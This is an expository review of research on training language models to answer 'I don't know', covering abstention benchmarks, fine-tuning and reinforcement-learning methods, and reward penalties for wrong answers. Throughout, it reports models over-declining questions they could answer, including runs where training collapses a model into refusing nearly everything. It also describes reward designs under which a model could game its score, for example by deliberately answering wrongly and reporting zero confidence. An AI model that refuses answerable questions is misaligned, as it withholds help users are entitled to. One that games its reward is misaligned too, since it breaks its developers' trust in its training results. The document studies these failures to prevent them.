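The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The grader, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main score is recall, the share of questions a model should abstain on where it did abstain. Qwen 2.5 32B did best with 71%, and GPT-4o reached 69%. Size made little difference. For example, Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

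The benchmark also covers the Tülu 3 8B versions that Huang and colleagues tested. The table combines the two sets of results. Coverage and risk refer to answers given with at least 95% confidence.

| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | Coverage (Huang and colleagues) | Risk (Huang and colleagues) | Accuracy on answerable questions (*AbstentionBench*) | Abstention recall (*AbstentionBench*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
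| Pretrained | 6.8% | 4.1% | 42% | 44% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 8.0% | 65% | 43% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 11.6% | 74% | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 28.4% | 13.5% | 75% | 51% |

DPO made this model abstain more on questions it should not answer, but also made it more confident in wrong answers to factual questions. Preference tuning may teach a model to recognise unanswerable questions without teaching it to estimate how reliable its recall is. A model can learn to detect a false premise or an unknowable future event from the question itself, but it needs that estimate to avoid naming the wrong author of a book.

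Recall rose similarly in the 70-billion-parameter version, from 49% to 57% after supervised fine-tuning and to 67% after DPO, before slipping to 66%. The exception was questions with missing context, on which the smaller model's recall fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

Part of the overall gain may come from training on similar questions, because Tülu's post-training data include the training set of CoCoNot, whose test questions are part of the benchmark. The gain therefore doesn't show that ordinary preference data teach a model to decline, but preference tuning evidently doesn't always make declining rarer, even though the bias against hedges alone would suggest that it does.

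The drop after reinforcement learning on checkable answers was only one or two points, which is small given the judge's error rate. A separate comparison shows a much larger effect from training models to reason. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the questions, compared with 66% for the Llama model it was built from. The model s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for the Qwen model it was built from. Developers trained both to imitate long worked solutions, so these drops don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not make it abstain more. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models.

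*AbstentionBench* has less evidence on over-declining. It reports that precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, is close to 100% for most models on most datasets. But precision depends on the mix of questions. If a test had 900 questions that a model should decline and 100 that it should answer, a model that declined them all would have a precision of 90%. On questions about recent events, precision fell after Tülu's post-training, so a larger share of the model's abstentions were on questions it should have answered. The benchmark has no forced-answer test, so it can't show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly.

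### Preference tuning for factual accuracy

Developers can also check facts to choose which replies to prefer. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLAME* that ordinary preference tuning encourages false claims because reward models tend to score long, detailed replies higher. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which breaks a text into single facts and reports the share that is correct. A model can raise this score by leaving things out. A biography with 14 correct facts and 22 wrong ones scores 39%, and cutting it to 7 correct and 5 wrong raises the score to 58%, even though half of the correct facts are gone.

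In a pilot experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies. After supervised fine-tuning on biographies it had written itself, the model gave on average 13.4 right facts and 21.8 wrong ones. They then applied DPO, using a method from Tian and colleagues (2024) that samples several replies from the model and treats those with higher FActScores as the preferred ones. The model then gave 15.4 right facts and 20.7 wrong ones, so it was slightly more accurate while giving slightly more facts overall.

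A different choice of pairs had the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues took the chosen biographies from a version of the model that could retrieve documents, and the rejected ones from the model without retrieval. The chosen biographies were more accurate, yet the trained model gave 12.7 correct facts and 34.9 wrong ones. They attribute the errors to facts in the chosen biographies that the model had never learned. Without the documents, it could imitate only the habit of stating unfamiliar details, so it made them up.

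Their full method, for Llama 2 70B, first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. For those that do, it fine-tunes the model on its own replies, then adds preference pairs chosen by the share of facts that are correct. To limit the loss of helpfulness, it discards pairs in which one reply follows the instruction much better than the other. The method raised FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points over standard supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On general instructions, an automatic judge preferred its replies 51.2% of the time, so helpfulness hardly changed.

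Lin and colleagues note that the tuned model gives less detail on unfamiliar subjects. Some of the missing detail would have been false, but the model may also have known some of it. Neither FActScore nor the judge's preferences can tell the false details from the ones the model knew. That would require a forced-answer test on each missing fact.

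## Teaching "I don't know" by example

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to decline, but the examples have to reflect which questions that model can answer. Researchers therefore test the model first, then write the example replies based on the results.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trained models of 3 to 13 billion parameters to decline or hedge when they don't know an answer. The model first answers each training question once, and the question counts as known if that answer matches the reference. In a version called R-Tuning-R, known questions keep their answers, unknown ones get a phrase such as "It is impossible to know", and the model is then fine-tuned on this mixture in the ordinary way. The main version teaches hedging instead, by keeping every reference answer and adding "I am sure" if the question is known or "I am unsure" if it isn't. Researchers call such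 methods refusal-aware instruction tuning, although "refusal" here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

A single answer may be right or wrong by luck, so other researchers sample several. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B answer each question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) also sampled ten answers, but their Absolute method counts a question as known if at least one is right. Their Multisample method replaces each wrong answer with an apology for not knowing and puts all ten responses into the training data.

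The table shows the training replies that result. It treats R-Tuning-R's single answer as a random draw from the ten.

| Right answers out of ten | R-Tuning-R | Absolute | Multisample | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decline | Decline | 10 decline | Decline |
| 4 | 40% chance of an answer | Answer | 4 answer, 6 decline | Decline |
| 9 | 90% chance of an answer | Answer | 9 answer, 1 declines | Decline |
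| 10 | Answer | Answer | 10 answer | Answer |

Cheng and colleagues therefore give a question the model gets right four times in ten the same label as one it never gets right, while Absolute gives it the same label as one the model always gets right. Each cut-off acts as a confidence threshold and so implies an error penalty. Requiring one right answer in ten corresponds to a λ of about 0.11, which barely penalises errors, while requiring ten in ten corresponds to an unlimited penalty. Cheng and colleagues chose their cut-off for simplicity. They also tried training on all the cut-offs together, with a line before each question stating the confidence level, so that users could make the model answer more or less readily without retraining it.

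### How right answers get lost

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 similar questions correctly. The chance of ten right answers in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the strictest cut-off labels about 89 of the questions "I don't know". If the model can't tell the questions apart, it fits these labels best by giving "I don't know" a probability of 89% every time. If it always picks the most likely reply, it will then decline all 100. It gives up 80 right answers to avoid 20 errors, which is worthwhile only if λ is above 4.

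Accurate labels can also teach a model to decline questions it could answer. Suppose the model reliably knows 40 of the 100 questions and always misses the other 60. If it can't tell the two groups apart, it learns to give "I don't know" a probability of 60% and again declines everything, including the 40 it knows. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this a static conflict in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They compared Llama 3 8B's internal representations of exam questions and found that known and unknown questions overlapped heavily. As in the 600/400 example, the 40 lost answers are avoidable only if better training could help the model separate the groups.

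Labels also become outdated, because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on the rest. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, performance improved on up to 69% of the questions that the model had got right less than half the time. On TriviaQA, which has open-ended trivia questions, it improved on only 12% to 23% of them. They counted even a small improvement, so "I don't know" may still have been the right response to many of these questions.

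Cheng and colleagues found that a model declines more often when a larger share of its training questions have "I don't know" as the answer. In their experiments on declining, Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every example with an answer, although Llama 3 8B could answer two-thirds of the MMLU questions.

### How many right answers are lost

Zhu and colleagues report that in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. The model lost more than a third of its right answers on each, which is unsurprising because a question it answered correctly nine times out of ten was still labelled "I don't know".

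Yang and colleagues measured the loss more directly by counting the questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly before training but declined afterwards. On TriviaQA, the model declined 10% of the questions it had previously answered correctly when trained with Absolute, and 16% with Multisample. On a set of factual questions not used in training, the figure for Multisample was 24%. The original model had answered about half of that set correctly, so the newly declined questions made up about 12% of the whole set. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, which understates this loss, because training also turned some wrong answers into right ones and the accuracy measure credits replies that express doubt but contain the answer.

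Some of the original model's right answers may have been lucky, but luck explains less of the declining on a third test, for which Yang and colleagues had the model write 1,000 simple questions and kept only those it answered correctly. Absolute declined 8% of them and Multisample 9%. A version that put phrases such as "I'm absolutely certain that" before its answers declined fewer than 4%. On TriviaQA, this version also declined more of the questions it couldn't answer than Absolute did, and its accuracy stayed within half a point of the original model's. Teaching a model to state degrees of confidence may therefore help it choose which questions to decline.

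The R-Tuning results illustrate the problem of stale labels. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the pretrained LLaMA 7B got 38% right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 64%. R-Tuning-R answered 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right, which is 38% of the whole set, the same share as the pretrained model. After fine-tuning, the model could evidently have answered many of the questions it had missed before.

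On MMLU, R-Tuning-R's loss looks larger but matters less, because most of the questions were beyond the model anyway. After ordinary fine-tuning it got 33% of them right, and blind guessing would get 25%. After R-Tuning-R, the same model answered only 10% of the questions and got 46% of those right, or 4% of the whole set. At λ = 1, ordinary fine-tuning scores −33.5 points per 100 questions and R-Tuning-R scores −0.7. At equal coverage, though, Zhang and colleagues found that R-Tuning's average risk was 8.1 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only for accuracy that withheld its least confident answers.

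### Attempts to limit the loss

Cheng and colleagues report that DPO reduces the over-declining caused by supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on half of the dataset, sampled its replies to the other half, and used those replies to build preference pairs. The pairs rank the right answer above "I don't know" for questions the model knows, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for questions it doesn't. DPO therefore trains the model on examples where declining is a mistake, while supervised fine-tuning includes no such examples.

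Zhu and colleagues instead changed which examples the model trains on. Their method, CRaFT, drops a question from the "I don't know" group if the model improves on it during the trial fine-tuning. It then keeps the known questions that the model answers with the most certainty and the unknown ones that it answers with the least. The table compares CRaFT with labelling by correctness alone, using Llama 3 8B. Right and wrong answers are percentages of all questions, and the score is right minus wrong, as at λ = 1.

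| Version | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | MMLU score | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| Prompted to decline if it doesn't know | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.0 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 16.9 |
| Plain labels | 63.9 | 21.6 | 42.3 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 32.2 |
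| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 32.6 |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-declining, but models trained with it gave fewer right answers, and fewer wrong ones, than models trained with plain labels in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets. On TriviaQA, neither method beat the original model at λ = 1. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy there by 12 points, so declining doesn't account for the whole drop.

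Zhu and colleagues conclude that CRaFT is better because they use a different score, which simplifies to

score = right − wrong × (R₀/W₀),

where R₀ and W₀ are the original model's shares of right and wrong answers. The error penalty is therefore R₀/W₀, and the matching confidence threshold is simply the original model's accuracy. On the science exam questions of ARC-Challenge, where Llama 3 8B started at about 81%, the score favours declining any question with a lower chance than that. It sets a stricter standard for stronger models, whatever the harm of an error.

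GRAIT, a 2025 method from several of the same researchers, selects and weights examples by their gradients, which describe how training on each one would change the model.

### Unfamiliar examples set the default reply

Two papers from 2024 help explain why a modest number of examples can change a model's behaviour so widely. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a model falls back on a default reply as questions become less familiar, and that the replies in its unfamiliar training examples determine this default. If those examples have specific answers, the model learns to give plausible answers of the same kind, and if they say "I don't know", it learns to decline. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that models learned examples containing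 new facts more slowly than examples containing facts they already knew, and hallucinated more as they learned the new facts.

A comparison by Yang and colleagues fits both findings. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same 8,000 questions. The model was unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of them, and for those, one copy learned the reference answers and the other learned to decline. On the simple questions that the original model had always answered correctly, the first copy got 87.7% right. The copy trained to decline got 95.9% right, even though it declined some of them.

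Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, traced declining to individual training examples. They used influence functions to estimate how slightly increasing the weight of each of 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data would change the trained model's probability of declining 300 questions that have no reliable answer. In one example predicted to encourage declining, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and is told that a fictional character doesn't have one. In one predicted to discourage it, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" and receives a confident comparison.

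Luo and colleagues then retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters after changing 1,600 examples, 2.5% of the data, from one end of the ranking or the other. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had no consistent effect, and sometimes moved the rate of declining in the wrong direction. Replacing the replies in those examples with statements of not knowing worked far better. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 47% to 60% or 63%, depending on which end of the ranking they rewrote. Rewriting 1,600 random examples raised it only to 50%. Even examples that had discouraged declining helped once their replies were rewritten, which supports the idea that the reply attached to a doubtful question matters most.

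The gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two types used to choose the examples. For questions with missing context, rewriting influential examples was often less effective than rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues describe the side effect as minor over-refusal because overall accuracy stayed near 70%. But in the version that reached 63%, precision fell from 77% to 68%. Together with the rise in recall, that drop implies the model declined roughly twice as many answerable questions as before. The test questions came from *AbstentionBench*, which can't show how many of those declined questions the model could have answered correctly.

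### When later fine-tuning removes declining

A model that already declines well may start guessing again after a company fine-tunes it on the company's own questions. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, reproduced this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The model then declined far fewer questions with false premises. When they trained it on "I don't know" examples, it regained much of the lost behaviour within 60 updates, which suggests it could still recognise such questions.

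They also looked for this ability inside the model. Before fine-tuning, they trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activity. The classifier still worked well after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's answers more than its ability to detect unanswerable questions. But a model can often detect a false premise from the question alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether its ability to tell which facts it knows survives equally well. The quick recovery could also come partly from learning a general habit of declining.

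Some of Shi and colleagues' results suggest such a habit. They tested the model on a mix of answerable questions and unanswerable ones about invented concepts. Retraining raised its F-score for spotting the unanswerable questions from 35% to 68%, but a model that declined everything would score 67% on a test with equal numbers of both. Retraining also narrowed the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable and answerable questions, from 14 percentage points to 9, and lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA from 30.7% to 27.1%.

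Their alternative is to restore a small part of the original model. They look for neurons that matter for declining but not for the new task, reset those that fine-tuning changed most, and adjust them to work with the rest. This takes 256 examples and changes 20% of the model's parameters. HotpotQA accuracy stayed at 30.3%, and the gap on invented concepts grew to 36 points. But the gap on false premises fell from 23 points to 18, so the repair made the model worse at telling those questions from answerable ones.

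## Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers

Developers who use examples to teach a model to say "I don't know" have to label them in advance, and the labels become outdated as the model learns. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model makes new attempts throughout training and a program scores each one. How often the trained model declines depends largely on how many points it gets for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

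### Rewarding only right answers

A reward for right answers alone favours guessing, as right-or-wrong grading does. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this reward affects models' responses to questions that have no answer. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less.

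Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. The model o3-mini had made these by, for example, deleting a condition or making it ambiguous. The model being trained earned the point on these problems by answering "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Although it had trained only on mathematics, it also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. That set contains no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

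On five sets of answerable mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy fell by up to 7 points compared with the reward for right answers alone. On grade-school problems it went from 90% to 85%. Song and colleagues don't report how many of the lost answers became "I don't know", but their reward does give a model a reason to decline hard problems. Suppose a share u of the training problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which ones. If it has a chance p of solving an answerable problem, answering earns (1 − u)p on average and declining earns u. Declining is better when

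p < u/(1 − u).

If 10% of problems are unanswerable, this cut-off is 11%, so only problems that the model nearly always misses are affected. If 50% are unanswerable, the cut-off is 100%, and declining is always at least as good as answering. When Song and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable problems from 0% to 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perhaps because that model was better at recognising unanswerable problems. Faulty labels may have added to the losses. In a manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's edits had not produced a proper unanswerable problem, so training may sometimes have rewarded "I don't know" on a solvable problem.

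### Taking off a point for a wrong answer

Most questions that a model gets wrong have an answer, and for these the reward has to score a wrong answer lower than no answer. Stating a penalty in the prompt may not be enough. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

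*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer (λ = 1). It used GRPO, which takes a group of attempts at the same question and credits each one with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If eight attempts include five wrong answers, two right ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is −0.375, so "I don't know" gets positive credit and becomes more likely. If five are right and two wrong, the average is +0.375 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. The credit for declining can therefore turn from positive to negative as the model learns to answer a question.

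With retrieved documents to read, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Its score at λ = 1 rose from 5.3 to 37.2 points per 100 questions. Wei and colleagues trained a second model in the same way, except that "I don't know" also lost a point, and that model almost never declined. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how many right answers the first model lost by declining. The table gives percentages of all questions, for Llama with retrieved documents.

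| Test set | Right, declining penalised | Wrong, declining penalised | Right, TruthRL | Wrong, TruthRL | Declined, TruthRL | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 60.3 | 39.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 6% |
| Natural Questions | 59.5 | 40.5 | 53.7 | 24.9 | 21.4 | 10% |
| HotpotQA | 62.9 | 37.0 | 52.3 | 14.9 | 32.8 | 17% |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 | 73.7 | 15.0 | 15.9 | 69.1 | 43% |

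On every set, TruthRL avoided at least two wrong answers for each right one it gave up, which is worthwhile at λ = 1. It gave up the largest share of right answers, more than two-fifths, on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. But only about one in six of the answers it withheld there would have been right, so declining them as a group was sensible. These figures come from comparing two separately trained models, and forcing the TruthRL model to answer might give different ones.

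Wei and colleagues also tested a subset of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL declined 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong. Declining is good behaviour when the model can't answer, but the subset leaves out hard questions that the model could have answered, so this test can't show whether TruthRL declines those too.

TruthRL's training on factual questions had little effect on how often the model declined mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the trained model declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on CRAG's factual questions with "I don't know" examples, in the manner of R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and got only 2.4% right. Some of that declining may have been appropriate, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions also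 cut GSM8K accuracy, to 16.3%.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for "I don't know", which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%, the same threshold as λ = 3. On CRAG, the model then declined 33.7% of questions, up from 24.0%. Wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.1. At λ = 3 this is a net gain, because avoiding those wrong answers is worth 10.8 points (3 × 3.6), more than the 6.1 lost from fewer right answers.

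### How a larger penalty can silence a model

Under a heavier penalty for wrong answers, a model may learn to decline nearly every question, including those it almost always gets right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even though the reward favours answering those questions.

Their starting condition is that the model's average chance of being right is below the confidence threshold. The 600/400 example meets this condition at λ = 4.5, where the average chance is 66% and the threshold is 82%. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 2.85, which is why answering everything scored −870.

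A language model uses the same weights for every question, so training cannot adjust its chance of answering each one separately. If it could, training would raise that chance for easy questions and lower it for hard ones, and Che and colleagues prove that the result would come close to Chow's rule. In their analysis, the tendency to answer has one part that all questions share and another that depends on an internal confidence signal, which can change the tendency only within limits. At the start, when the model answers nearly everything, the hard questions push the shared part down with a combined strength of 1,140 points, while the easy ones push it up with 270. The shared part therefore falls, which lowers the chance of answering easy questions too.

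The usual penalty for straying from the original model, or anchor, ought to limit such a fall. Let a be the chance of answering a question, v the log-odds of answering it, and v₀ those log-odds before training. Training then pushes v in proportion to

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

Here m is the average points gained by answering, p − λ(1 − p), and β is the strength of the anchor. The first term in the bracket comes from the reward and the second from the anchor, and the factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, the reward barely pushes it to answer easy questions, and the anchor barely pulls it back towards its original behaviour. The model also makes so few attempts that training has almost no right answers to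 reward.

The anchor's total penalty is also small. The usual anchor is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, taken from the trained model to the original. For a model that originally answers 88% of all questions, the penalty for declining everything is log(1/0.12) × β, or about 2.1β per question. In the 600/400 example, declining everything would raise such a model's score by about 0.77 points per question before the anchor is counted. Declining everything therefore scores better than the original behaviour unless β is above about 0.36, and Che and colleagues put typical values between 0.001 and 0.05. If developers measured the divergence in the opposite direction, the penalty would grow without limit as the chance of answering approached zero, and the model would keep answering at some low rate.

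A developer could easily miss the collapse, because the training curve would show steady improvement. In the example, the average reward would climb from −0.77 towards 0 as the model stopped answering. The developer would need to record coverage to see the problem.

GRPO causes another distortion when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight attempts say "I don't know" and one gives an answer. That answer gets a credit of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever penalty the developer chose. When answers are this rare, the effective penalty is therefore 1, and training encourages the model to answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With λ = 4.5, that threshold should be 82%.

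### Silencing questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using short factual questions and λ = 4.5. To meet the starting condition, they built a training mix in which 80% of the questions were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and the other 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. Each reply had to begin with one of two symbols, for answering or declining, so the researchers could read the exact chance of answering from the model's probabilities.

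The researchers tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. Before training, the model's median chance of answering them rather than declining was 1.000. After ten updates it was at most 0.008 in all three runs, and after 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. They forced 256 answers to each question at several points in training. In each run, accuracy on between 432 and 461 of the 500 questions stayed above the 82% threshold at every check, with 95% confidence for each question. Declining those questions was therefore over-declining, even with the heavy penalty for wrong answers.

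A control run kept the same training questions, random draws and anchor, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median chance of answering the 500 easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the collapse came from the reward signal on the hard questions. On a fixed batch of questions at the end of training, the strength of the reward signal was 0 in the collapsed models and 108 in the control. The strength of the anchor's signal in the collapsed models was below 0.000000001.

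They repeated the experiment once with a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, this model answered only about half of the questions it could answer when it was given the option to decline. Its median chance of answering fell sharply within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more. The median then recovered somewhere between updates 6,310 and 7,943 and returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65 because the model still declined many questions. In the matching control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten updates and then to 1.0. A developer who had stopped the main run after 5,000 updates would have had a model that declined almost everything, with no sign that it would recover.

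### How large a penalty a model can withstand

The starting condition is equivalent to a limit on the penalty λ. Answering every question earns a positive average reward as long as λ is below p/(1 − p), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In the 600/400 example, the limit is 660/340, or about 1.9. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the limit on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which gives a limit of 2.34. They trained it for 100 updates at four penalties and tested it on 500 new problems.

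| Penalty compared with the limit | λ | Confidence threshold | Runs | New problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 4 times | 9.38 | 90% | 2 | At least 99% in both |

At 1.25 times the limit, the starting condition held, but the model still answered 94% of the problems. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model improving and its answers disappearing. In this run, accuracy on the training problems the model chose to answer passed the 75% threshold within 40 updates, so answering became worthwhile before the model stopped answering. At four times the limit, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, short of the 90% needed to make answering worthwhile, and the model stopped answering between updates 40 and 80.

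Accuracy on answered problems rose from 71% to 79% in one of the runs at the lowest penalty. The model declined very few problems in that run, so most of the gain probably came from it getting better at mathematics rather than from declining hard problems.

With the penalty at 1.25 times the limit, the model declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1% of the others. With the penalty at four times the limit, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts. Many of these were probably still worth answering at that penalty, although eight right answers don't prove that the model's chance of solving a problem is above 90%, and Bottman and Oblomkov didn't force the trained models to answer.

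Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to work out which characters in a puzzle are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. At λ = 20 the model learned to decline every puzzle. At λ = 10 it declined 97% of the easier puzzles around update 80 but only 10% by update 300, while still declining more than 95% of the harder ones. Mohamadi and colleagues think the model was learning where to decline, while Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that it was improving fast enough to avoid a collapse. These runs had no anchor, so a collapse can happen without one. The anchor matters in Che and colleagues' account because developers may expect it to prevent a collapse.

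A model can also lose right answers without a collapse. At λ = 1, the puzzle model declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again after each "I don't know", its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. It had answered fewer than 2% of the puzzles wrongly, so it must have declined about a fifth, most of which it could solve when asked again. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because a blind guess about five people is right only once in 32 times. But this doesn't show that the model would usually have been right if it had been forced to answer the first time. It reasons before it replies, and its reasoning may have gone wrong on an attempt that ended in "I don't know" but not on the next one.

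On harder mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with penalties (λ) up to 10 and saw no collapse. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. At λ = 1 it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, nearly halving its errors while losing one right answer per 100 questions. At λ = 10 it declined 34%, got 63% right and got fewer than 3% wrong. It lost about three right answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile at λ = 10 but would not be at λ = 1. The threshold for answering at λ = 10 is 91%, above the 88.6% accuracy of the model trained without a penalty. The starting condition for collapse therefore very probably held, yet the model still answered most problems.

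Collapse also happens outside question answering. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0, and stopping at a nearby safe square earned an amount in between. When the safe square earned 0.4, the network soon went there every time, although every maze had a route to the goal. The same happened at every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, but at 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square. They also found that this kind of reward could lead Qwen3 models to decline every mathematics problem.

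### Keeping the decision to decline out of training

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and also report how confident it is. Developers would apply the threshold only when people use the model, and withhold answers whose confidence falls below it. The training reward is

2y + 1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the reported confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is smallest on average when c equals the model's true chance of being right. The model never stops answering in training, so every attempt provides information about both the answer and the confidence.

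The reward has to give enough weight to correct answers. Without the 2y term, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.79 on average by reporting 30%. It could score 1 by always getting the question wrong and reporting 0%, so training would make it worse at hard questions. Che and colleagues show that the weight on y must be greater than 1 to rule this out in all cases.

They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mix of questions. With the 82% threshold applied, it answered about 80% of the questions it could reliably answer, up from 47%. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single 7-billion-parameter run, these figures reached 98% and 94%. The smaller model still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have given, because its confidence estimates were too imprecise. These estimates came from a simple classifier attached to the model's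 internal activity, so the results don't show that a model would do as well if it stated its confidence in words.

Mohamadi and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both compared models trained directly to decline with models trained to state a confidence, applying a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards. The models trained to decline did better on mathematics in both comparisons, though Mohamadi and colleagues saw this advantage only when wrong answers carried a penalty. Neither comparison tests the proposed repair, because the confidence-trained models stated their confidence in words and were trained with a weight of 1 on correctness, which Che and colleagues consider too low.

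Arora and colleagues keep declining as an option in training but change what the training maximises. If c is now the reward for declining, their objective for each question is

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong)).

A slight increase in a small probability changes its logarithm a lot, so a successful attempt at a question gets much more weight if it is the model's only success than if most attempts succeed. This keeps up the pressure to solve problems after the model has started declining most of them. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a Qwen3 model trained with c = 0.8, equivalent to λ = 4, got 8.9% wrong, compared with 79.1% for a model trained only to be right. The first model's share of right answers was 3.1 points lower, so it lost about one right answer for every 23 errors it avoided. Other designs adjust the reward according to how difficult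 each question is for the model.

### Where penalties have not caused collapse

Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why TruthRL and a similar method, TIAR, reduced hallucination without making models decline everything. Both methods used λ = 1, which already makes the effective penalty 1, so the distortion from dividing by the standard deviation makes no difference. The training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering earned more reward on average than declining. Che and colleagues add that a rising average reward would not by itself rule out a collapse into declining everything.

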